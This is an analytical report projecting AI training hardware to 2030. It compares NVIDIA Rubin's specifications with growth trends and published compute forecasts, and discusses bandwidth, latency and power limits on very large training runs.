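Memory and NVLink bandwidth affect training through utilisation, although they don't appear in the identity. Forecasts of text generation use memory bandwidth directly. For example, a B300 spends 114 milliseconds reading memory for one driving decision, and Parsa and colleagues project that this time will fall below 100 milliseconds around 2027. At Rubin's 19.2 TB/s, the memory reads would take 48 milliseconds.

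### A projection for 2030

To project a specification from 2026 to 2030, a forecaster multiplies it by (1 + annual growth rate)⁴. The table starts from Rubin's specifications and applies the V100-to-B100 growth rates.

| | Rubin, 2026 | Annual growth | Growth over four years | Projected GPU, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 throughput | 4 PFLOP/s | 46% | 4.5-fold | 18 PFLOP/s |
| HBM bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 37% | 3.5-fold | 67 TB/s |
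| NVLink bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 29% | 2.8-fold | 8 TB/s |
| TDP | 2.3 kW (reported) | 13% | 1.6-fold | 3.7 kW |

Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, one such GPU would perform 18 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 5.6 × 10²² FLOP during the run. Dividing 10²⁹ by this gives 1.8 million GPUs.

| Annual growth in peak compute | Throughput per GPU in 2030 (PFLOP/s) | GPUs needed (millions) |
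|---|---|---|
| 69% (the MIT group's trend for top GPUs) | 32 | 1.0 |
| 46% (V100 to B100) | 18 | 1.8 |
| 35% (Epoch AI's trend for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic) | 13 | 2.4 |
| 20% (Epoch AI's lowest figure) | 8.3 | 3.9 |

The two lowest rates exclude most of the gains from Tensor Cores. Forecasts based on the 69% and 35% trends differ by a factor of 2.4 after four years and would differ by a factor of 9 after ten.

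The other inputs matter about as much as the growth rate. Lowering utilisation from 40% to 30% raises the number of GPUs needed to 2.4 million, as does lowering the growth rate to 35%. Training in FP8 would reduce the number. NVIDIA's benchmark results imply that Rubin can deliver about 3,200 TFLOP/s in FP8 on a mixture-of-experts model, twice the 1,600 it delivers in BF16 at 40% utilisation. If that advantage lasted until 2030, 0.9 million GPUs would be enough.

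The calculation also assumes that a run in 2030 uses GPUs from 2030, but large clusters usually contain older ones. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 large AI systems. The H100 did not make up more than half of the total performance in their dataset until July 2024, over two years after NVIDIA announced it. If the 2030 run used GPUs with the performance projected for 2028, 8.5 PFLOP/s each, it would need 3.8 million of them.

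Power may be harder to obtain than chips. At 3.7 kW each, 1.8 million GPUs would draw 6.6 GW. If the ratio of total power to GPU power is the same for the whole site as for a Rubin rack at its maximum rating, the site would need about 10 GW. The largest AI data centres today are approaching 1 GW.

### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Published forecasts use the same identity with different inputs. Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in 2024. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to 2030. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimated the computing power behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed the largest data centres that companies plan to open by 2028.

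Several of these forecasts count computing power in H100-equivalents, which is the total throughput of all the chips divided by that of one H100.

| Forecast | Main hardware assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | FLOPS per watt grows 28% a year, and training moves to FP8 | A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, using 6 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Throughput per chip and number of chips each grow 60% a year | A system with 2 million chips in 2030, using 9 GW and costing $200 billion |
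| Dean, 2025 | Throughput per unit of chip area grows 35% a year, and chip production 65% | 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Companies complete their planned sites | One site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 |

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a leading training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI expected power to grow much less because it assumed that hardware would become four times as efficient, that FP8 would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

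Epoch AI then estimated how large a run each possible bottleneck would allow.

| Bottleneck | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips (20–400 million H100-equivalents) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in communication and calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

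The ranges are wide mainly because of assumptions about supply. To estimate the power available for a training run spread across several sites, Epoch AI expected US data-centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW to AI. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of that share for one training run, which gives a central estimate of 8 GW.

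Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than this forecast assumed. On paper, counting power for the rest of the site, Rubin has about 8.7 times as much FP8 throughput per watt as the H100 had in BF16, already more than the eightfold gain that Epoch AI expected by 2030. But at the 3,200 TFLOP/s that the benchmarks imply, Rubin does only about four times as much useful computation per watt as Llama's training run achieved.

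Current sites are still far smaller than the forecast requires. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that lasts three times as long as Llama's needs about 14 million H100-equivalents, assuming FP8 and 40% utilisation. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. If the largest planned site opens on time in January 2028 and growth continues at the pace of current plans, one site could reach 14 million in late 2029, just early enough for a run that finishes in 2030.

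Pilz and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from trends in the largest AI systems between 2019 and early 2025. Each year, throughput grew 2.5-fold, power use doubled, and cost grew 1.9-fold. The projected system has 2 × 10²² FLOP/s of 16-bit throughput, or about 10 PFLOP/s per chip. The per-chip figure is lower than the 18 PFLOP/s projected from Rubin, but reasonable for a system whose chips are one or two years old.

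At 40% utilisation, the system could perform 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days. A real run would probably be smaller, because owners also use their systems for experiments and serving customers. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company systems had about ten times the throughput that the largest known training runs needed.

Forecasts based on the trend have so far been too low. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. If that number grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest system would have about 920,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2.

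Dean (2025) split growth in the world's AI computing power into improvements in chips and growth in the number produced. The main limits on production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the supply of that high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dean expected the capacity for each to double every year, but reduced this to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to make. With chips also improving 1.35-fold a year, total computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year.

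Dean estimated the size of a training run by multiplying the world's total H100-equivalents by one company's share and the fraction of that share used for training. For a run from April 2026 to March 2027, he used a total of 38 million, a company share of 14% and a training fraction of 36%, which gives 1.9 million H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation for a year, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

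World computing power has grown somewhat faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts growth in 8-bit capacity at 2.6-fold over the past year. The projected run would require an average of 1.9 million H100-equivalents, but the largest single site had about 760,000 in May 2026, so a developer would have had to combine several sites.

Dean overestimated Rubin's 16-bit performance, expecting 6 PFLOP/s when Rubin reaches 4 PFLOP/s. Dean expected a larger chip, a new manufacturing process and other, smaller improvements to make Rubin 2.4 times as fast as the fastest Blackwell version. The power estimate of 3,300 W per GPU, which includes power for the rest of the data centre, was close to the 3,470 W that Rubin's maximum rack rating implies.

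Dean's H100-equivalents are based on throughput multiplied by the number of bits, which gives 989 TFLOP/s × 16 bits = 15,800 for the H100. Rubin's figure is 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8, so it counts as either 4.0 or 8.8 H100-equivalents. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, a total based on FP8 will grow much faster than one based on BF16, and forecasts in the two units will no longer be comparable.

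Epoch AI's June 2026 list relies on companies' building plans instead of chip trends. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected Colossus 2 to become the largest site in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site to exceed that capacity until October 2027. By November 2026, it had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.5 million.

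In a separate outlook for 2026, Epoch AI started from forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of the year, 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier. It expected their computing power to grow about fourfold because newer chips are more efficient. This implies a gain of 33–60% in computing power per watt in one year, more than the long-run rate of 29%. A shift from older chips to Blackwell could produce such a gain once, but the same gain would be a poor assumption for every year.

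### Why utilisation falls in very large runs

All these forecasts take utilisation as an input. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how utilisation changes as training runs grow in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. They found that on H100s in eight-GPU servers, a three-month run starts to lose utilisation at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of GPUs could finish the run in three months.

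The problem arises because training steps have to happen in order. A developer trains a model on one batch of tokens at a time, and the next batch can't start until the model's parameters have been updated. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. A dense model with N parameters then takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP.

Two runs with batches of 4 million tokens show the effect.

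| | Run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.41 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Tokens | 8.2 trillion | 260 trillion |
| Steps | 2 million | 65 million |
| Time per step in a 90-day run | 3.8 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| H100s at 40% utilisation | 6,500 | 6.5 million |

The larger run uses 1,000 times as many GPUs, but each step contains only 32 times as much work. Each GPU therefore does about a thirtieth as much work per step, in smaller matrix multiplications. These involve fewer operations per byte of data moved, so the GPU spends more of its time waiting for data.

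### Bandwidth

In their simplified calculation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each server as one large processor and ask how big its pieces of work must be to keep it busy. For a fixed run length, batch size and number of layers, their formulas lead to

largest efficient run ∝ network bandwidth⁴ × memory bandwidth² ÷ peak throughput⁴

Higher peak throughput lowers the limit on the size of an efficient run because a faster processor finishes each piece of work sooner, so the pieces must be larger to cover the time spent moving data. From the A100 server (with 40 GB GPUs) to the H100 server, throughput rose 3.2-fold, network bandwidth 2-fold and memory bandwidth 2.2-fold. The largest efficient run on the H100 is therefore 2⁴ × 2.2² ÷ 3.2⁴ = 0.74 times the size of the largest on the A100.

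At the V100-to-B100 growth rates, and assuming the network improves as fast as NVLink, the limit would rise by only 15% a year, while the largest training runs grow fivefold a year.

The researchers also built a full simulation that searches for the best way to divide the work. They defined the limit as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The table gives their results for dense models.

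| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| V100 servers | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 servers | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 servers with a tenth of the latency | 10²⁹ |
| H100s all connected at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100s with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

Latency is the delay before a transfer or calculation starts, however little data it involves. Cutting latency to a tenth raises the limit 5-fold, and connecting every GPU at NVLink speed raises it 20-fold. Making both changes raises it 2,500-fold, because after either change alone, the other bottleneck soon becomes the constraint.

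A developer can go past the bandwidth limit by accepting lower utilisation. In one typical case, utilisation falls with the cube root of the number of GPUs, so eight times as many GPUs give four times the speed.

### Latency and batch size

When latency is the limit, adding GPUs doesn't help at all. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives this limit in three steps. With a batch of B tokens, the run needs 20N ÷ B steps. In each step, every layer needs at least two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and each of these takes at least a minimum time. The whole run must fit into the time available:

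(20N ÷ B) × 4 × layers × latency ≤ time

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum time of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and used 9 microseconds in total to allow for the network. At that latency, the largest model with 120 layers that could be trained in three months, using batches of 4 million tokens, has almost 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

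Even that would leave most of the GPUs idle much of the time. Keeping them busy requires sending many small parts of each batch through the layers one after another, which takes longer. Latency therefore begins to reduce utilisation at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth of the absolute limit under the same assumptions.

Larger batches would relax both limits, because each step would contain more work and the run would need fewer steps. But each extra token in a batch helps less than the last. The researchers use an estimate in which the progress from one step is

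progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch size raises this to two-thirds, so twice the computation per step produces only a third more progress.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, but nobody has established how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. With a faster growth rule from another research group, their limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. Epoch AI gets 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with a third rule. The choice of growth rule changes the limit by more than any hardware improvement that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested. Models with fewer, wider layers would also raise the limit, but the researchers found little evidence on how much quality such models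 would lose.

Some of the other assumptions make the limits too high. The simulation assumes that no GPUs fail and that mixture-of-experts models spread tokens evenly among the experts. But a longer run raises both limits in proportion to the square of its length, so extending a run from 90 to 216 days would raise the H100 limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 10²⁹ FLOP.

### What newer hardware changes

The simulation's H100 servers have eight GPUs, each with 50 GB/s of external network bandwidth in each direction. A Rubin rack has 72 GPUs with 225 GB/s each. In the simplified formula, a group nine times as large has an 81-fold higher bandwidth limit, because its throughput, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth all grow ninefold. Rubin's better specifications per GPU raise the limit another 50-fold, to about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP in BF16 for transfers between racks. The same formula gives about 3 × 10³¹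 FLOP for transfers over NVLink inside a rack.

These estimates are rough, since a 20% error in network bandwidth would change the result by a factor of two. But both are well above 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, where latency begins to reduce utilisation. With Rubin racks, latency and batch size would probably limit a run before bandwidth does.

Faster GPUs alone would lower the limit. With B200s in eight-GPU servers and the H100's network, it would fall from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The improvement depends on larger NVLink domains and faster networks, and a forecast that extrapolates only peak throughput omits them.

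Latency has improved more slowly than any other major hardware specification since the V100, according to Epoch AI, so the absolute limit on the size of a training run has probably moved little. That limit is still about 200 times the 10²⁹ FLOP projected for 2030. Training at the projected scale would not be possible at full efficiency on H100 servers, but data movement alone should not prevent 40% utilisation on Rubin-style racks.

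Cost may matter sooner. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would cost more than a trillion dollars at the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour.

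## Did the V100-to-B100 trend predict Rubin and its successors?

Projecting the B100 two years ahead at the V100-to-B100 growth rates predicts Rubin's dense 16-bit throughput to within 8% and its NVLink bandwidth almost exactly, but it underestimates Rubin's memory bandwidth and overestimates its 16-bit efficiency by a factor of 2.4.

The table compares the projections with the specifications that NVIDIA has listed for Rubin since October 2026. The TDP of 2,300 W is still unconfirmed.

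| | B100, 2024 | Annual growth | Projected for 2026 | Rubin | Rubin relative to projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit throughput (PFLOP/s) | 1.75 | 46% | 3.7 | 4.0 | 8% higher |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 37% | 14.9 | 19.2 | 29% higher |
| NVLink bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.8 | 29% | 3.0 | 3.0 | equal |
| TDP (W) | 700 | 13% | 890 | 2,300 | 2.6 times as high |
| Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt | 2.5 | 29% | 4.2 | 1.7 | 58% lower |

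The compute projection was close only because two large errors cancelled out. The trend implied that efficiency would rise 1.7-fold and power 1.3-fold in two years. Instead, 16-bit efficiency fell by 30% and power rose 3.3-fold. Compared with what the trend implied, a developer with a fixed number of GPUs therefore has about as much 16-bit compute, but a developer with a fixed power supply has less than half as much.

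The errors are reversed in FP8. Applying the same growth rates to the B100's FP8 figures gives 7.4 PFLOP/s and 8.3 TFLOP/s per watt. Rubin reaches 17.5 PFLOP/s and 7.6 TFLOP/s per watt, so the efficiency projection is slightly too high, but the throughput projection is less than half the actual figure. NVIDIA widened Rubin's Tensor Cores for FP8 and FP4 only, so no single growth rate could have fitted both 8-bit and 16-bit throughput.

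Rubin's 16-bit gain came from more processing blocks and a faster clock. TSMC makes the chip on a 3 nm process, which let NVIDIA fit in 336 billion transistors, 60% more than Blackwell has. Chu and colleagues report that the number of active blocks rose from 160 on the GB200 to 224 and the clock from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz. Together, those increases would make 16-bit throughput 1.75 times the GB200's, but NVIDIA lists only 1.6 times, perhaps because Rubin runs 16-bit work at a lower clock. The gain over the B100 is larger, at 2.3 times, because the B100 has a low clock.

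HBM4's doubled width alone would have kept memory bandwidth on trend. At Blackwell's data rate per pin, eight HBM4 stacks would supply 16 TB/s, 7% above the projection. The rest of the gain came from faster pins. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA asked memory makers for speeds well above the HBM4 standard because it wanted to catch up with AMD's competing MI450. A trend fitted to NVIDIA's past products can't account for that kind of competitive pressure.

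### How strong is the test?

One generation is a weak test, and the result depends heavily on which chip is the starting point. Replacing the B100 with the B200 gives a 2026 projection of 5.1 PFLOP/s, which is 28% too high, while treating the B200 as a 2025 product lowers the projection to 3.2 PFLOP/s, which is 19% too low. The B100, which few customers ever received, happens to give the most accurate projection of the three.

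Rubin's performance also doesn't show which published growth rate is right. Starting from the B100, the MIT group's 69% a year gives 5.0 PFLOP/s, which is too high, and Epoch AI's 35% a year for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives 3.2 PFLOP/s, which is too low by a similar amount. Epoch AI's lowest rate, 20% a year, gives 2.5 PFLOP/s and is clearly less accurate.

Repeating the projection for earlier GPUs gives a better idea of the usual error. Each row below projects two years ahead, using only the growth from the V100 to the newest GPU then available.

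| GPU projected | Growth measured from | 16-bit throughput | HBM bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth | 16-bit FLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | V100 to A100 | 42% too low | 5% too high | 6% too high | 16% too low |
| B100 (2024) | V100 to H100 | 29% too high | 29% too low | 22% too low | 8% too low |
| Rubin (2026) | V100 to B100 | 7% too low | 22% too low | correct | 140% too high |

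Both earlier compute projections missed by far more than the one for Rubin, so the close match in 2026 was partly luck. The 2024 projection would have been almost exactly right for the B200, however. The efficiency projections had the smallest average error before Rubin and by far the largest error for Rubin, so accuracy over one or two generations is evidently a poor guide to accuracy in the next.

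Errors of 20–30% over two years are tolerable in most forecasts of training compute because the number of GPUs is usually more uncertain. They matter more over longer periods, since a projection that falls 25% further behind every two years is wrong by a factor of two after six years.

Dean's more detailed forecast did not do better, since its 16-bit figure for Rubin was 50% too high.

### How Rubin's specifications changed before it shipped

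The test would have given a different result at almost any earlier date, because NVIDIA revised Rubin's memory bandwidth several times. The last column shows the growth rate from the B100 to Rubin that each announced figure implies.

| Date | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Implied rate per pin (Gb/s) | Implied annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.3 | 27% |
| Later in 2025 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 60% |
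| January 2026 | 22 | 10.7 | 66% |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 55% |

NVIDIA advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth when it first outlined Rubin. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* then gave 20.5 TB/s, and NVIDIA raised the figure again at CES. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributes the last increase to competition from AMD, and Chu and colleagues give the same explanation for the overall increase.

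Memory makers struggled to meet the new target. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues expected the first Rubin GPUs to ship with closer to 20 TB/s. They also judged that Micron, one of the three HBM makers, was effectively no longer a candidate to supply Rubin. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* also gave a figure of about 20 TB/s. The specification NVIDIA published in October was slightly lower.

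NVIDIA cut NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3.0 TB/s in the same revision. It told the website Wccftech that the earlier specifications were preliminary design targets and that the final ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). That explanation covers both cuts and gives no separate cause for the NVLink one. Supply problems at memory makers could explain only the HBM cut, since NVLink does not use HBM. NVIDIA also raised one specification, the bandwidth to the network outside the rack, from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s per GPU.

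The cuts went further on the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 board. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that its total memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s and its capacity from 2.3 to 2 TB. Each GPU therefore has about 250 GB at 16.3 TB/s, close to what seven working memory stacks would provide instead of eight.

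The NVL8 version of Rubin is arguably the B100's closest successor, because both are for eight-GPU boards. Its memory bandwidth is only 9% above the projected 14.9 TB/s, so much of the apparent error in the memory projection comes from comparing a B100 on a board with a Rubin GPU in a rack.

Compute figures changed much less. SemiAnalysis listed 33.3 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 when it gave the 20.5 TB/s memory figure, and NVIDIA now lists 35. TecStudio reports small cuts in training throughput, from 280 to 270 PFLOP/s in FP4 and from 140 to 130 in FP8. These totals match an eight-GPU board, but the figures for a single GPU in a rack did not change. NVIDIA sets the number and width of a chip's multipliers during design but relies on suppliers for memory speed, so announced bandwidth needs a wider margin of error than announced compute.

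In March 2025, the trend appeared to overestimate Rubin's memory bandwidth by 15%. By January 2026, the same projection appeared to be 32% too low, and it is now 22% too low. The NVLink projection has matched exactly only since the October revision. Before that, it was 17% below the announced 3.6 TB/s.

The specifications for the older GPUs in the series are those of shipped products, so adding an announced figure mixes targets with final specifications. It is better to wait for the datasheet of a shipping product, or to use a range until one exists. For Rubin's memory bandwidth, that range would have had to run from 32% below the final figure to 15% above it. Subtracting a fixed percentage from every announced figure would not work, because the H100 shipped with more bandwidth than NVIDIA had announced.

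Measured results are less likely to need correction than announced specifications. NVIDIA says the independent Rubin benchmarks published before October already used hardware with the production specifications, so those results need no correction.

### Rubin Ultra, Kyber and Feynman

NVIDIA plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new architecture, Feynman, in 2028. Reports from SemiAnalysis suggest that Rubin Ultra will be much smaller than NVIDIA first planned and that the rack designed for it will be late. NVIDIA disputes the delay.

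At GTC in March 2026, NVIDIA still presented Rubin Ultra as a package with four large dies, twice as many as Rubin. heise online's *Kyber Rack* gives a size of 800 mm² per die and a launch date in the second half of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* reports that the package was to have 1 TB of memory, about 3.5 times as much as Rubin, and that 144 packages were to fit into a new rack called Kyber.

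By July, SemiAnalysis had reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra in favour of a two-die version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* attributes the change to concern about whether NVIDIA could manufacture such a complex package. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design Spec Issues* relays rumours of low manufacturing yields, warped packages, and problems with the speed and capacity of HBM4. It also describes a possible workaround in which NVIDIA would pair two-die chips on a board to keep the announced performance.

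Whether Rubin Ultra will be above or below the trend depends largely on its number of dies. Extending the trend three years from the B100 gives 5.4 PFLOP/s of dense 16-bit throughput for 2027. A four-die package with twice Rubin's throughput would reach 8 PFLOP/s, 48% above the projection. A two-die package that otherwise matched Rubin would stay at 4 PFLOP/s, 26% below it. If NVIDIA pairs two-die packages on a board and counts the pair as one GPU, the listed throughput could still be 8 PFLOP/s, so forecasters will need to check what NVIDIA counts as a GPU.

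Memory supply is a further constraint, since memory makers already have difficulty supplying enough HBM for Rubin and a package with 1 TB would need far more. Conventional memory has also become much more expensive, which Chu and colleagues say affected the Rubin CPX, a companion chip for processing long prompts. NVIDIA designed the chip around GDDR7, a conventional graphics memory, because GDDR7 was cheaper than HBM and the chip did not need much bandwidth. As conventional memory prices rose, HBM became less expensive by comparison, because long-term contracts partly fix its price. NVIDIA then began to explore versions of the chip with HBM, which would add to demand for the scarcer memory.

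Separately, SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that the Kyber rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. The reported cause was that the midplane, the circuit board that connects the rack's other boards, was too hard to build. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Rubin Ultra would then have to launch in the existing 72-GPU rack.

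NVIDIA responded within a day that its chip roadmap was intact. *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* (Mujtaba, 2026) treats this as a full denial and points out that earlier rumours of Blackwell delays proved unfounded. But Kyber is a rack, so it could be delayed even if the chip roadmap stays on schedule. A week later, Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin hardware but did not address the reported Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

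Neither side has a perfect record. SemiAnalysis was wrong about the B200 boards in 2024, but its estimate of about 20 TB/s for Rubin's memory bandwidth was close. Mujtaba wrote in July that Rubin had entered production with the specifications NVIDIA had announced, three months before NVIDIA lowered two of them. The Kyber report is specific about the faulty part, which NVIDIA's reply did not mention. A delay is therefore more likely than not, but 2027 remains possible.

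A delay to Kyber would affect large training runs mainly through communication. Kyber would have doubled the NVLink domain from 72 GPUs to 144. NVIDIA can also enlarge the domain by connecting several racks with optical links. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe two such systems from GTC 2026, the NVL576 for Rubin Ultra and the NVL1152 for Feynman. James reports that the NVL576 is also likely to be delayed or to ship only in small numbers.

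NVIDIA has used the name NVL576 for two different systems. In March 2025, it referred to a single Kyber rack with 144 packages of four dies each, and NVIDIA counted each of the 576 dies as a GPU. The system presented under that name in 2026 spans several racks. A forecaster who assumes the two are the same could overestimate the size of the earlier rack by a factor of four.

NVIDIA's roadmap lists Feynman for 2028. If the V100-to-B100 trend held for the four years after the B100, Feynman would have 7.9 PFLOP/s of dense 16-bit throughput, 28 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 5.0 TB/s over NVLink. That 16-bit throughput would be nearly twice Rubin's. NVIDIA could reach it with more silicon or a new manufacturing process, but might not try if it keeps favouring smaller number formats.

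### A 2022 forecast of a ceiling

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu predicted that GPUs built from today's kind of transistor would stop improving between 2027 and 2035. They expected performance in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) to level off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model has two parts. The first relates a GPU's performance to its features, and the second projects how those features will change as transistors approach their physical limits. They fitted both to data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that almost all past progress came from changes in transistor size and the number of cores (the small processors that work in parallel on a GPU). They assumed that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a single silicon atom. Smaller transistors make room for more cores, so in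 the model performance levels off once transistors stop shrinking.

NVIDIA lists Rubin at 130 TFLOP/s in FP32, so it has already passed the bottom of the predicted range, 100 TFLOP/s, a year before the earliest predicted date. This rules out a ceiling of 100 TFLOP/s, but the top of the range, 1,000 TFLOP/s, is still 7.7 times Rubin's speed. FP32 throughput grew by about 26% a year from the V100's 15.7 TFLOP/s to Rubin's 130. At that rate, a GPU would reach 1,000 TFLOP/s in about 2035, the last year in the forecast.

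Rubin passes 100 TFLOP/s only because it has two large dies, each of which reaches 65 TFLOP/s. Its total is therefore little evidence of how fast a single die can be. NVIDIA can keep raising the throughput of a package by adding dies, even after transistors stop shrinking.

It is also unclear which 32-bit figure to compare with the upper limit. An NVIDIA table reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists 400 TFLOP/s for 32-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin, a figure that probably reflects the use of Tensor Cores. By that figure, Rubin is already within a factor of 2.5 of the limit.

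Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's predicted ceiling on FP32 performance was the wrong measure for AI training even when they published it. The V100's Tensor Cores had reached 125 TFLOP/s in FP16 five years earlier, and Rubin's 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 is four times their upper limit for FP32. Most of the gains in training came from matrix units and smaller number formats, so their model could be entirely right about transistors and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and still set no limit on training hardware. The plateau they predicted cannot be tested until at least 2027.
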